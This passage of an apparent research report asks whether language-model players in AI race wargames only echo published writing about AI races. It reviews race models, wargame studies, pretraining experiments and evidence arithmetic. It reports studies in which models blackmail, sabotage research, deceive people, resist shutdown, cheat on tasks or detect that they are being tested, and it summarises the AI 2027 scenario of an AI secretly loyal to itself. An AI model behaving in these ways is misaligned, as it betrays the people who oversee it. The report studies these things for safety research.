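# Do language-model players in AI race games only repeat what has been written about AI races?

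## Simulated players, race models and the published writing on AI races

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to be the first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. People worry about such races largely because safety work takes time, so a developer who stops to do it falls behind one who does not. Researchers have studied the problem with mathematics, with games in which people act out a race, and recently with games played by large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A *simulated player* is a language model prompted to choose the moves of a state, a company or a leader in a game.

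Some researchers want simulated players only to reveal possibilities they had not considered. Others treat the players' moves as evidence for or against a theory of how races go. The second use is risky because language models learn from published text, which includes the theories.

### A race model, and why it is hard to check

A *race model* is a formal model of actors who trade safety for speed to develop advanced AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early and very simple one. Each of several competing teams has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance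 of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

The teams' preferences also matter. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on *enmity*, written e. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team therefore has a reason to cut corners and a reason not to. In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by changing its choice alone. Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, where µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. Winning rather than watching a rival win is worth s times the enmity e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the added risk of disaster, ε, matters in the one case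 out of n in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal gives the equilibrium safety level, s = µ/(en), or full safety wherever that formula comes to 1 or more.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle on one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If enmity (e) falls to one half, two teams take full precautions while five still run a 60% risk. Most people would guess that more rivals and more hostility raise the risk. The model's less obvious third prediction is that knowledge raises it too. With two teams and µ and e both at 1, the risk rises to 67% once each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. The risk is also 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, because a leader with a close runner-up cuts its precautions.

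Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest building trust between groups, encouraging teams to merge, and steering research towards methods in which recklessness adds little speed. This advice is more useful if real developers behave like the teams in the model, which maximise expected utility, share one level of enmity and go straight to equilibrium. Armstrong and his co-authors list unequal enmities, fuzzy information and a race that unfolds over time as refinements they left out.

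It is hard to see how anyone could find this out by observing real AI races, because there are no finished ones to compare. If the present race ended in disaster, that one outcome would fit a predicted risk of 50% about as well as one of 80%, and nobody could rerun the race with three fewer companies. Enmity and µ also have no agreed measure. Theorists have added many race models since 2013. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) reviewed them in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and concluded that direct empirical evidence remains limited.

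### Why researchers turn to games

Games can supply the missing cases. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames to political scientists for studying rare events or matters on which evidence is hard to observe. In a famous example from 1964, senior officials of the Johnson administration played two games about Vietnam, named Sigma, in which step-by-step escalation turned out slow, expensive and ineffective. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, said in an interview with the institution that these games foretold the war. Historians can identify this success because they know how the war went, but it is little evidence of how often such games are wrong.

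Intelligence Rising is a game about AI races in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Recurring storylines included firms racing, firms stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and blocs forming along national lines. The losing side often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI, and theft of AI systems or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. However, the evidence consists of the facilitators' own reflections, and the designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race, so the players' behavior is weak evidence that states and firms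 will race.

Laboratory experiments are more tightly controlled. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, paired participants in a race game and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. But any method that relies on people is slow. Schneider's first large series of games, on cyber weapons and nuclear command, took three years and 580 players, who formed about 115 teams to compare. She wants many repetitions with different samples, because you can't tell from a single run whether a result is a lasting pattern or particular to that day. Most games at the US Department of Defense are run just once or once a year.

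Human players can also repeat what they have read. Schneider found that officers from NATO countries had a sophisticated understanding of nuclear stability, while officers in South America who played the same game were more likely to strike early at the other side's nuclear forces. She suggests that the NATO officers were drawing on fifty years of discussion about nuclear stability. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed something similar over four years, as their participants arrived knowing more and more about AI risk. But people have read different things, or read the same things more or less closely, whereas a thousand runs of one language model all draw on the same training.

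### Language models as players

Language-model players are still attractive because they can play a game a thousand times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three language models against one another as leaders in a nuclear crisis and argues that such players could get through thousands of games, which would be prohibitively expensive with people. His own tournament had 21 games. Experiments with language models also avoid the ethical limits that apply to human subjects. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, ran an exercise about an AI incident in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. The same exercise takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more.

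The moves available to players differ greatly from game to game. In a fixed-menu game, the designer lists the permitted moves and the rules determine the result of each. Hogan and Brennen describe earlier language-model wargames that allowed 7 types of move in one case and 27 in another, and the Safe/Unsafe race game allows two. Menus make it easy to count players' choices and compare them with a formula or a human sample. But Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who gave the Safe/Unsafe game to language models, warn in *Humans Are More Diverse* that a valid move does not prove that the player understood the game.

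In free-form play the player says in its own words what it would do, and any action possible in real life is allowed. Hogan and Brennen built a system for this, Snow Globe, at the laboratory arm of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. In one Snow Globe game, two invented Central Asian countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, want the same province. Each leader is played by a language model, whose prompt contains the record of the game so far, a description of its character, and the question of what action it takes in response. Each leader states its plan without seeing the other's. Another language model, the *control*, acts as umpire. The software instructs it to combine the two plans into one story of what happens next and to include unexpected consequences. In a longer game, that story goes into the record and the next move begins.

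The output varies at random, so repeated runs give a spread of outcomes. Hogan and Brennen ran a single one-year move twenty times for each of three pairings of leaders. With two "doves", told to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out once. With a dove leading Azuristan and a "hawk" leading Crimsonia, it broke out four times, and with two hawks, fourteen times. They offer this as a test of realism and rightly advise against putting much faith in the raw probabilities. It is not a demanding test, because the hawks' instructions told them to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. The result shows that the players respond to instructions, but not that they respond as leaders would.

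In a menu game with fixed rules, what a language model learned from text can affect only the moves. In Snow Globe, where play is free-form, it can also affect the outcomes, because a language model decides whether a plan works, who is provoked and what goes wrong. If the literature on rivalry between states is full of crises that escalate, both the simulated leaders and the umpire have learned from it.

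### What the players have read

Developers make a language model in two main steps. In *pretraining*, they have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. To predict a Pentagon report, a thriller and a game theory paper well, the model has to learn how each kind of text tends to continue. Nothing in the procedure marks the report as fact and the thriller as fiction. In *post-training*, the developers use narrower training to encourage the behaviour they want, such as following instructions and refusing to help with crimes. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

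A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used, after training. Here it contains the rules, the scenario and the role. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a simulated player's move depends on both the prompt and the earlier training, and the two can conflict. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in later work with the CIA, responses from a small language model, Mistral 7B, frequently leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this clashed with its assigned character. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did so less.

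Developers seldom publish full lists of their training text, so an outsider can rarely prove that a given paper was in it, but the likely contents are fairly easy to guess. *Racing to the Precipice* dates from 2013, and dozens of papers and reports cite it or extend its argument. The training text probably also includes deterrence theory, such as Thomas Schelling's Cold War writing on threats and commitment, Herman Kahn's on the "ladder" of escalation, and decades of commentary on both. Payne counts this strategic literature among the likely sources of his players' skill. News coverage of the rivalry between the United States and China is probably there too, including American reports on wargames about Taiwan.

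The best-known AI race scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against its American competitors. China "wakes up" in mid-2026, nationalises its AI research and considers a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. In February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's best system, and the American government draws closer to the company. Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted a long stretch of the text there, and each such copy is another chance for the story to enter a training set.

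Dates limit what a language-model player could be repeating. According to Brennan and colleagues, Mistral 7B's knowledge ends in 2022, so it cannot have learned from *AI 2027*, though it could have learned from the 2013 race model. The published sources are also less independent of each other than they look. *AI 2027* lists wargames among its influences, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have published their game's recurring storylines, in which Taiwan often comes up and theft is routine. A later language model may learn from the scenario, the accounts of games and the press reports, and then play China in a new game.

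Suppose a language model playing China steals the American weights. It may have worked out from the position and the payoffs that theft is to its advantage, or it may be following the usual plot of stories about AI races. The move looks the same in both cases. This report uses *echo* for play that follows published writing about races and would be the same whether or not that writing describes real actors correctly. An echo need not copy word for word, and it may happen to be true, since some of those who write about governments know them well. But it is not independent evidence of how real actors would behave. If the writers were wrong about how China would act, a player that echoes them would be wrong in the same way, however many times the game was run.

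Payne's paper mixes the two readings. He reports that his players' reasoning supports Schelling's and Kahn's ideas, and at one point suggests that they worked out Kahn's logic from the situation in front of them. But in his conclusion he attributes their abilities partly to the strategic literature they had encountered. If the reasoning came from that literature, it supports those ideas less than it seems to, and a formal treatment of circularity shows exactly why.

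Do simulated players in AI race games repeat what people have written about AI races, and if so, what can we still learn from their play? Even if the published ideas are false, the games might, for instance, reveal consequences of those ideas that the writers missed, or show how a language model would advise a government that asked it about a real crisis.

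## How published stories about AI shape a language model's choices

Published writing can affect a simulated player's move through pretraining, post-training, the wording of the prompt, and the record of the game so far.

### From text to move

If companies in the training texts usually hurry when they find a rival close behind, a model gives hurrying a high probability in that situation after pretraining. Developers call the model at this stage a *base model*. It has no fixed character and will continue a general's speech as readily as a pacifist's.

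Post-training changes these probabilities and gives the model a default character, the helpful assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out one view of this process, in which post-training assembles the assistant from characters the model learned in pretraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this view in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then gave them all the same further training. Models that had read about different specs could end up with different values.

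The prompt then makes some of the learned tendencies more likely to show. Fernández Domingos and Han told the people in their experiment that they represented companies in a "technological race" and were competing for "technological supremacy". Such words make a language model's prompt resemble some texts more than others, and the model becomes more likely to continue it the way those texts usually continue. "China", "lead" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would bring the prompt even closer to *AI 2027* and the policy papers around it. A *narrative prior* is a tendency, triggered by the story around a task, to act in a certain way regardless of the task's rules and payoffs.

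In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested their company's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. They think that under another name, the model partly detaches from the character it learned in safety training and falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do in a dramatic story. The same could happen in AI race games, where a simulated player nearly always has a name other than the model's own.

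After each round, the software adds the moves to the prompt, so they also influence the model's next choice. One Unsafe choice at the start of the race game puts a company ahead, and from then on the record contains a leader and a laggard. Pham and colleagues point out that a single action can affect every later round in this way. A narrative prior that directly affects only the opening move can therefore shape the whole game.

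How a model reacts to a long record of past rounds also depends on its training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of model at three stages of training. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds in games where each player is tempted not to cooperate, and they saw either the last two rounds or the last forty. With the longer record, base models cooperated about 1 percentage point less on average, models that had learned from example answers about 8 points less, and those with further post-training about 11 points less. The number of past rounds a designer shows the players may therefore change the result.

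### Recall, plots and theories

In word-for-word recall, the model reproduces a passage or a known answer. If a game involves two unnamed laboratories and a player calls its company OpenBrain or its system Agent-4, the recall is easy to spot, because both names come from *AI 2027*. Recall is harder to see when the model knows the solution to a famous game. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave anonymous payoff tables to a model that recognised familiar games by name. It succeeded on 34% of the two-by-two tables, 18% of the three-by-three and 2% of the five-by-five. Researchers have several tests for this kind of leakage.

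A player can also follow a familiar plot, such as stealing the leader's system, without repeating anyone's words. We should suspect this if the player steals even when the rules make theft worthless, or if the reasons it gives are about destiny and high stakes and never mention the payoffs. The suspicion is stronger if the player's moves change when the story changes but the rules stay the same.

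The third possibility is that the player applies a theory it has learned from papers. It might have learned the idea that a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions, and apply it in a position that no paper describes. In the transcript, it would compare payoffs, anticipate its rival's moves and change its mind when the numbers changed. But a player that had read no theory and reasoned well would do the same, because much of game theory is a written account of sound reasoning.

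A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is repeating an argument it has read or working it out. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games, including this one. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the tenth and last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Game theory courses teach the argument for defecting in the last round, but a clever beginner could also work it out. A model would make the same move in either case, and would probably give the same explanation.

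A player that reasons from the rules and a player that repeats published race theory will choose differently only in games the theory doesn't fit. Race models assume that recklessness adds speed. If skipping safety work gained nothing in a game, a player reasoning from the rules would keep its precautions, while a player applying the theory out of habit would drop them. Most race games build the theory's assumptions into their rules, so this difference can't appear. Even sound reasoning about the game doesn't show how a government would behave, since governments may not reason that way.

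*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three grounds for thinking that models reason in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and do not just remember. The situations are new, models from different developers play in different styles, and their written reasons adapt to the opponent. These are good arguments against word-for-word recall, but they do little to rule out that models apply theory learned in training. A general theory is useful in new situations, and different training could produce different styles. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines players' private reasoning to study theories of war by Schelling and others, though it says it does not aim to show that the players mirror states. A model that has read Schelling may explain itself in his terms for that reason alone, so written reasons do little to rule out learned theory either.

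### An experiment on the training text

The most direct way to test whether writing about AI changes a model's choices is to change the writing it is trained on. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web.

The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out documents about AI or hostile machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one set of documents and behaved well in the other. Other language models wrote almost 15 million of these documents, in the form of research papers, news stories, lectures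 and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, from a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the action that the researchers counted as misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 "article" questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

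| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had the largest effect. They cut the score from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The documents about badly behaved AIs raised the first score by 6 points and did not change the second.

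The model trained on ordinary text may have had no settled tendency to misbehave, even though it scored 45%, because choosing at random would score 50%. It was also the model most swayed by which option came first, and averaging over both orders pulls its score towards 50%. The filtered model is better evidence about real published writing, since its lower score suggests that ordinary text about AI does push choices towards misbehaving.

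All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives the scores when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between ordinary text and text with well-behaved AIs shrank from 36 points to about 25. Without that instruction, the two scores were 35% and 13%, so post-training had made the best model slightly worse.

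Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs finished below the baseline, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same kind of documents only in the last tenth or last hundredth of base training, the models finished above the baseline, at 42% and 43%. We therefore can't safely infer from the number of race stories on the web that a finished model will race.

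The experiment also did not involve any races. The documents and the questions were about AIs, whereas a simulated player usually takes the part of a government or a company. I'd be surprised if text about governments had no comparable effect on a model playing one, but that needs its own experiment. Each question offered one choice between two actions, with no rival and no second round. The models were far behind the frontier, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance. The documents also closely resembled the test. Old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less.

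### Does the effect last in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a similar experiment on a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In more realistic tests, with conversations and tasks, the order mostly disappeared, and on one test of conversations the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved ones.

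At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the principles that Claude should follow. The model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories narrated the characters' reasons as well as their actions, which may be why they worked where the rewritten novels didn't. But the models, documents and tests also differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

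Some people have accused the team behind *AI 2027* of teaching AIs to misbehave by writing about it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining is a minority influence, since Claude behaves mostly like the assistant its developers trained and hardly at all like the Terminator. It adds that one more story makes very little difference. The team has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it cites an experiment in which documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks made it cheat more, until simple post-training removed most of the effect. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has written about this danger, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

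Post-training is a weaker reason to discount the influence of published stories in race games. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly covered an AI acting on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining where post-training gave it little guidance. Developers presumably don't train their models much on leading a state through an arms race, so published stories may influence a model's choices more there than in everyday chat. Any single story is a tiny part of the training data, but a model can still repeat a pattern found in thousands of similar texts.

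### Whether post-training makes players cautious

Post-training can also push a simulated player away from the usual story. This may be why the small model in the Snow Globe games kept leaning towards negotiation, whatever character it played. In a race game, the label "Unsafe" might be enough to have this effect, because developers reward their models for avoiding unsafe things. Pham and colleagues found that changing how players had to express their choice could change their later actions, even though the rules stayed the same.

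In Affonso's experiment, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. He thinks this is consistent with training that penalises extreme answers. By contrast, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Across successive models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% at OpenAI and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size was.

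Studies that compare a model before and after post-training often find less cooperation afterwards. Liu and colleagues had players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. With forty rounds visible, base models contributed between 57% and 60% of the time, almost regardless of how much a contribution returned. After full post-training, they contributed less and responded more to the return, contributing 42% of the time when it was highest and 31% when it was lowest. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar inside one small model, Llama-3-8B. The base version strongly favoured cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and the post-trained version corrected towards defection in its last layer.

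In a race, less risk-taking favors choosing Safe, but less cooperation favors the faster option, since a rival may not give up speed too. Post-training could therefore produce a cautious player or a suspicious one, depending on the developer and the game. It also won't necessarily make players more like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with human participants in psychology experiments and found that post-training widened the gap in every domain. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap grew by 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, on a standard scale where a difference of 0.2 counts as small.

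### Players that recognise a test or a game

A player may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and change its behaviour as a result. It might choose Safe more often if it detects a safety test, or gamble more if it decides that nothing is at stake.

Transcripts show only part of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights for a pattern of internal activity that separates test questions from ordinary requests. At each model's best layer, the separation scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model then answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, and another model judged whether the answers showed any awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers showed none. The internal pattern barely predicted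 which answers would mention a test, but artificially strengthening it in four of the models generally made such mentions more common.

The internal difference already existed in base models and became clearer after the first stage of post-training. This fits the idea that models learn what tests look like from text. Frontier models can openly remark on testing often enough to spoil an assessment. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge the alignment of one such model for this reason.

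Race games need a different standard for awareness than safety tests do. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count a remark such as "this feels like a simulated scenario" as awareness, even when the model hedges it. In a race game, the prompt often makes clear that the player is in a game, so that remark tells us very little. It matters more whether the player says what the researchers must be looking for, or which game this is, and then acts on it.

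Models can often name a game from its rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, by changing the descriptions and keeping the structure. In the milder disguises, a substantial share of the summaries of the models' reasoning named the original game. Far fewer did in a story version, yet the models played about as well, which suggests that they were working out their moves rather than retrieving them. These shares are a lower bound on how often the models recognised the game, because a model may recognise a game without mentioning it. If a player in a race game writes "this is a prisoner's dilemma", some of its reasoning may come from existing theory about that game, but a player may also use that theory without mentioning it.

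## Why agreement with a race model can be circular

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether a move echoes existing writing about AI races, so they have to decide how much it should count as evidence. A test of a race model is a *circular check* if its evidence comes from players that learned their behaviour from that model or from writing that shares its assumptions. Checks can be more or less circular, and simple arithmetic shows how much evidence remains at each degree.

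### How much one race should count

Suppose a race model predicts that companies in a certain position will race, and a simulated player in that position does race. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly this supports the race model. It is the probability that the player races if the race model is right about real actors, divided by the probability that it races if the race model is wrong. Multiplying the old odds on the race model by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

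Suppose that a player that echoes what has been written about AI races always races. Suppose also that a player that doesn't echo behaves roughly as real actors would, so it races with an illustrative probability of 0.8 if the race model is right about those actors and 0.2 if it is wrong. If there is no chance that the player is echoing, seeing it race once multiplies the odds that the model is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

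Now suppose the chance of an echo is 0.8. The player races with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 if the race model is right, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it is wrong. The ratio is 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14. Because the player is very likely to race either way, seeing it race raises the probability that the model is right from 50% to only 53%.

Running the game many times may not solve this problem, because all the runs share one language model's training. If the language model echoes in the first game, it probably echoes in all of them. The probability that it races in all ten of ten games is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.821 if the race model is right, and almost exactly 0.8 if it is wrong. The ratio is about 1.03, so racing in all ten games is weaker evidence for the race model than racing in a single game. A player that didn't echo would race in all ten games only 11% of the time even if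 the race model were right, so an unbroken run of races mostly suggests an echo.

| Chance of an echo | Ratio after one race in one game | Ratio after ten races in ten games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 12 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.14 | 1.03 |

Even a 1% chance that the language model is only repeating what has been written about AI races cuts the likelihood ratio for ten races from about a million to 12. From a thousand runs we can learn very precisely how one language model plays, but if it always races, we learn almost nothing about companies.

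The calculation assumes that an echo affects all the runs or none. If each game instead had a separate 80% chance of an echo, ten races would multiply the odds by 3.8. Changing the story between games might make the runs a little more independent, but rerunning an identical prompt would not.

Some variety between runs is weak evidence that a player is responding to anything real. Suppose the player races in eight games out of ten. If an echoing player always races, it could not have produced this record, and the record multiplies the odds that the player is responding to something real by about 4,000. But an echoing player could plausibly race nine times in ten, because the output varies at random. In that case the same record multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

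### When a player refuses to race

With an 80% chance of an echo, a single refusal has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the race model is right and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it is wrong. The ratio is 0.25, the same as if the player could not echo, because a player that echoes never refuses. The chance of an echo makes agreement with the race model weak evidence but does not weaken disagreement. Simulated players would therefore be more useful for finding faults in race models than for confirming them.

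However, safety training can also produce a refusal. Suppose the echo has probability 0.5, a trained caution that always refuses has 0.3, and play that tracks real actors has 0.2. A refusal now has probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34 if the race model is right and 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 if it is wrong. The ratio is 0.74, which lowers the probability of the race model from 50% to 43%. A race has a ratio of 0.66/0.54, or 1.22. A refusal is still stronger evidence than a race, but the gap is much smaller.

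Comparing two versions of a game avoids some of this problem. For example, Armstrong and his co-authors predict a higher risk when two hostile teams each know their own capability. A player that always races, or is always cautious, would act the same with and without this knowledge, so it would not produce the predicted difference. Finding that difference would be better evidence than a high rate of racing, unless the player had learned the prediction.

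### Evidence that the theory helped to make

John Worrall and other philosophers of science argue that a fact gives a theory little support if the theorist used the fact to build the theory. If someone sets the enmity in a race model so that the predicted risk comes out at 50%, a later report that the risk is 50% does not confirm the model. With simulated players, the theory instead helped to produce the evidence. In both cases, the two would agree even if the theory were false. Some philosophers deny that a theory's history matters in itself, but they can still accept that the agreement gives little support here, because the likelihood ratio falls either way.

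A dispute about invented conventions shows how hard it is to establish that models' behaviour is independent of what they have read. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a *naming game*. Paired players each pick a symbol, earning 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Groups settled on one symbol with nobody in charge, which the researchers described as the spontaneous emergence of a convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the models might just be reproducing what they had read about such games. They showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, but fewer predicted that the whole group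 would converge.

"Observationally equivalent" means that both explanations predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the two explanations predict different things. The models' stated strategy was for players to lock in their first successful symbol. If every pair did so, different pairs would be stuck with different symbols and the group would never agree. But the groups did agree, and a small committed minority could later overturn the convention, which players following a memorised script should have resisted. In groups of Llama 3.1 players, the convention sometimes switched without a committed minority. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model acts on what it has read about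 it, though they admit this is hard to test conclusively.

This defence works well for the naming game but much less well for AI race games. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game in which the winning symbol could not be predicted from anything written. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers, which is one of the best-known results in economics. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. An AI race game is closer to the ultimatum game, because the literature describes the expected result at length.

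In many games, copies of one model play each other, so what a player does also depends on an opponent trained on the same text. If that opponent always proposes an even split, the game can't show whether the player would accept a low offer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) avoids this by giving each model a fixed schedule of offers. A race game could similarly have every player face the same prepared rival, which sometimes pulls ahead and sometimes slows down.

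### Models that have read the theory under test

The best case for simulated players comes from economics. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, call language models *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They think economists can use them in much the same way, by giving them goals and information and seeing what they do.

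They describe two paths by which a model learns about people. On the explicit path, it learns the findings and theories that social scientists have published. On the implicit path, it learns from news, reviews, negotiations and other text in which people act and explain themselves. The figure of 4 for a player that doesn't echo depends on the implicit path. Unless the player has learned from records of what companies and governments did, there is no reason for its moves to depend on whether the race model is right about them. The implicit path also provides little material on AI races, because companies publish little about how they weigh safety against speed, and governments publish less.

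Horton and colleagues consider the worry that language models only behave as the theories in their training data say people behave. They compare a bad student, who has memorised the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, with a good one, who has learned what a Nash equilibrium is and can find one in a new game. They think language models are often like the good student, and that following published theory may even be desirable, "assuming the underlying theory is correct". This is reasonable if the aim is to work out what a trusted theory implies in a new situation. But someone testing a race model is trying to find out whether the theory is correct, so they can't assume that it is. A language model that had learned a false theory well could apply it correctly to a new game and still make wrong predictions.

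They liken simulations to economic theory rather than to data, and say that results about people still need to be confirmed with human subjects. They found that instructions based on a theory made their players behave more like human subjects, but thought it too strong to conclude that the theory was literally true of humans. They also accept that a simulation can support a false claim. If language-model players echo what has been written about AI races, this is most likely to happen with the false ideas that writers repeat most.

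An experiment by Horton and colleagues suggests how to find evidence that isn't circular. The economist Ryan Oprea had shown that people value complicated sums of money in the same lopsided way as lotteries, even when no risk is involved. Horton and colleagues put similar questions to five language models. The three more capable ones mostly gave the expected value, but they showed the human pattern when told that they were "very bad at math". The researchers searched the literature for a robust report of this link between mathematical ability and lopsided answers and found none. They conclude that the models probably learned the link from many examples of people solving problems, but they say that only human data can settle the dispute about Oprea's result.

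The equivalent for AI races would be a pattern in how companies respond to rivals that nobody has yet described. If simulated players showed it and company records later confirmed it, the simulation would have revealed something beyond the published theory. A search for earlier descriptions of the pattern could miss some, because no one can read all the text a model was trained on. Agreement between models from different developers wouldn't rule out an earlier description either, because those developers collect much of the same text.

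### Assumptions in the rules, the players and the judges

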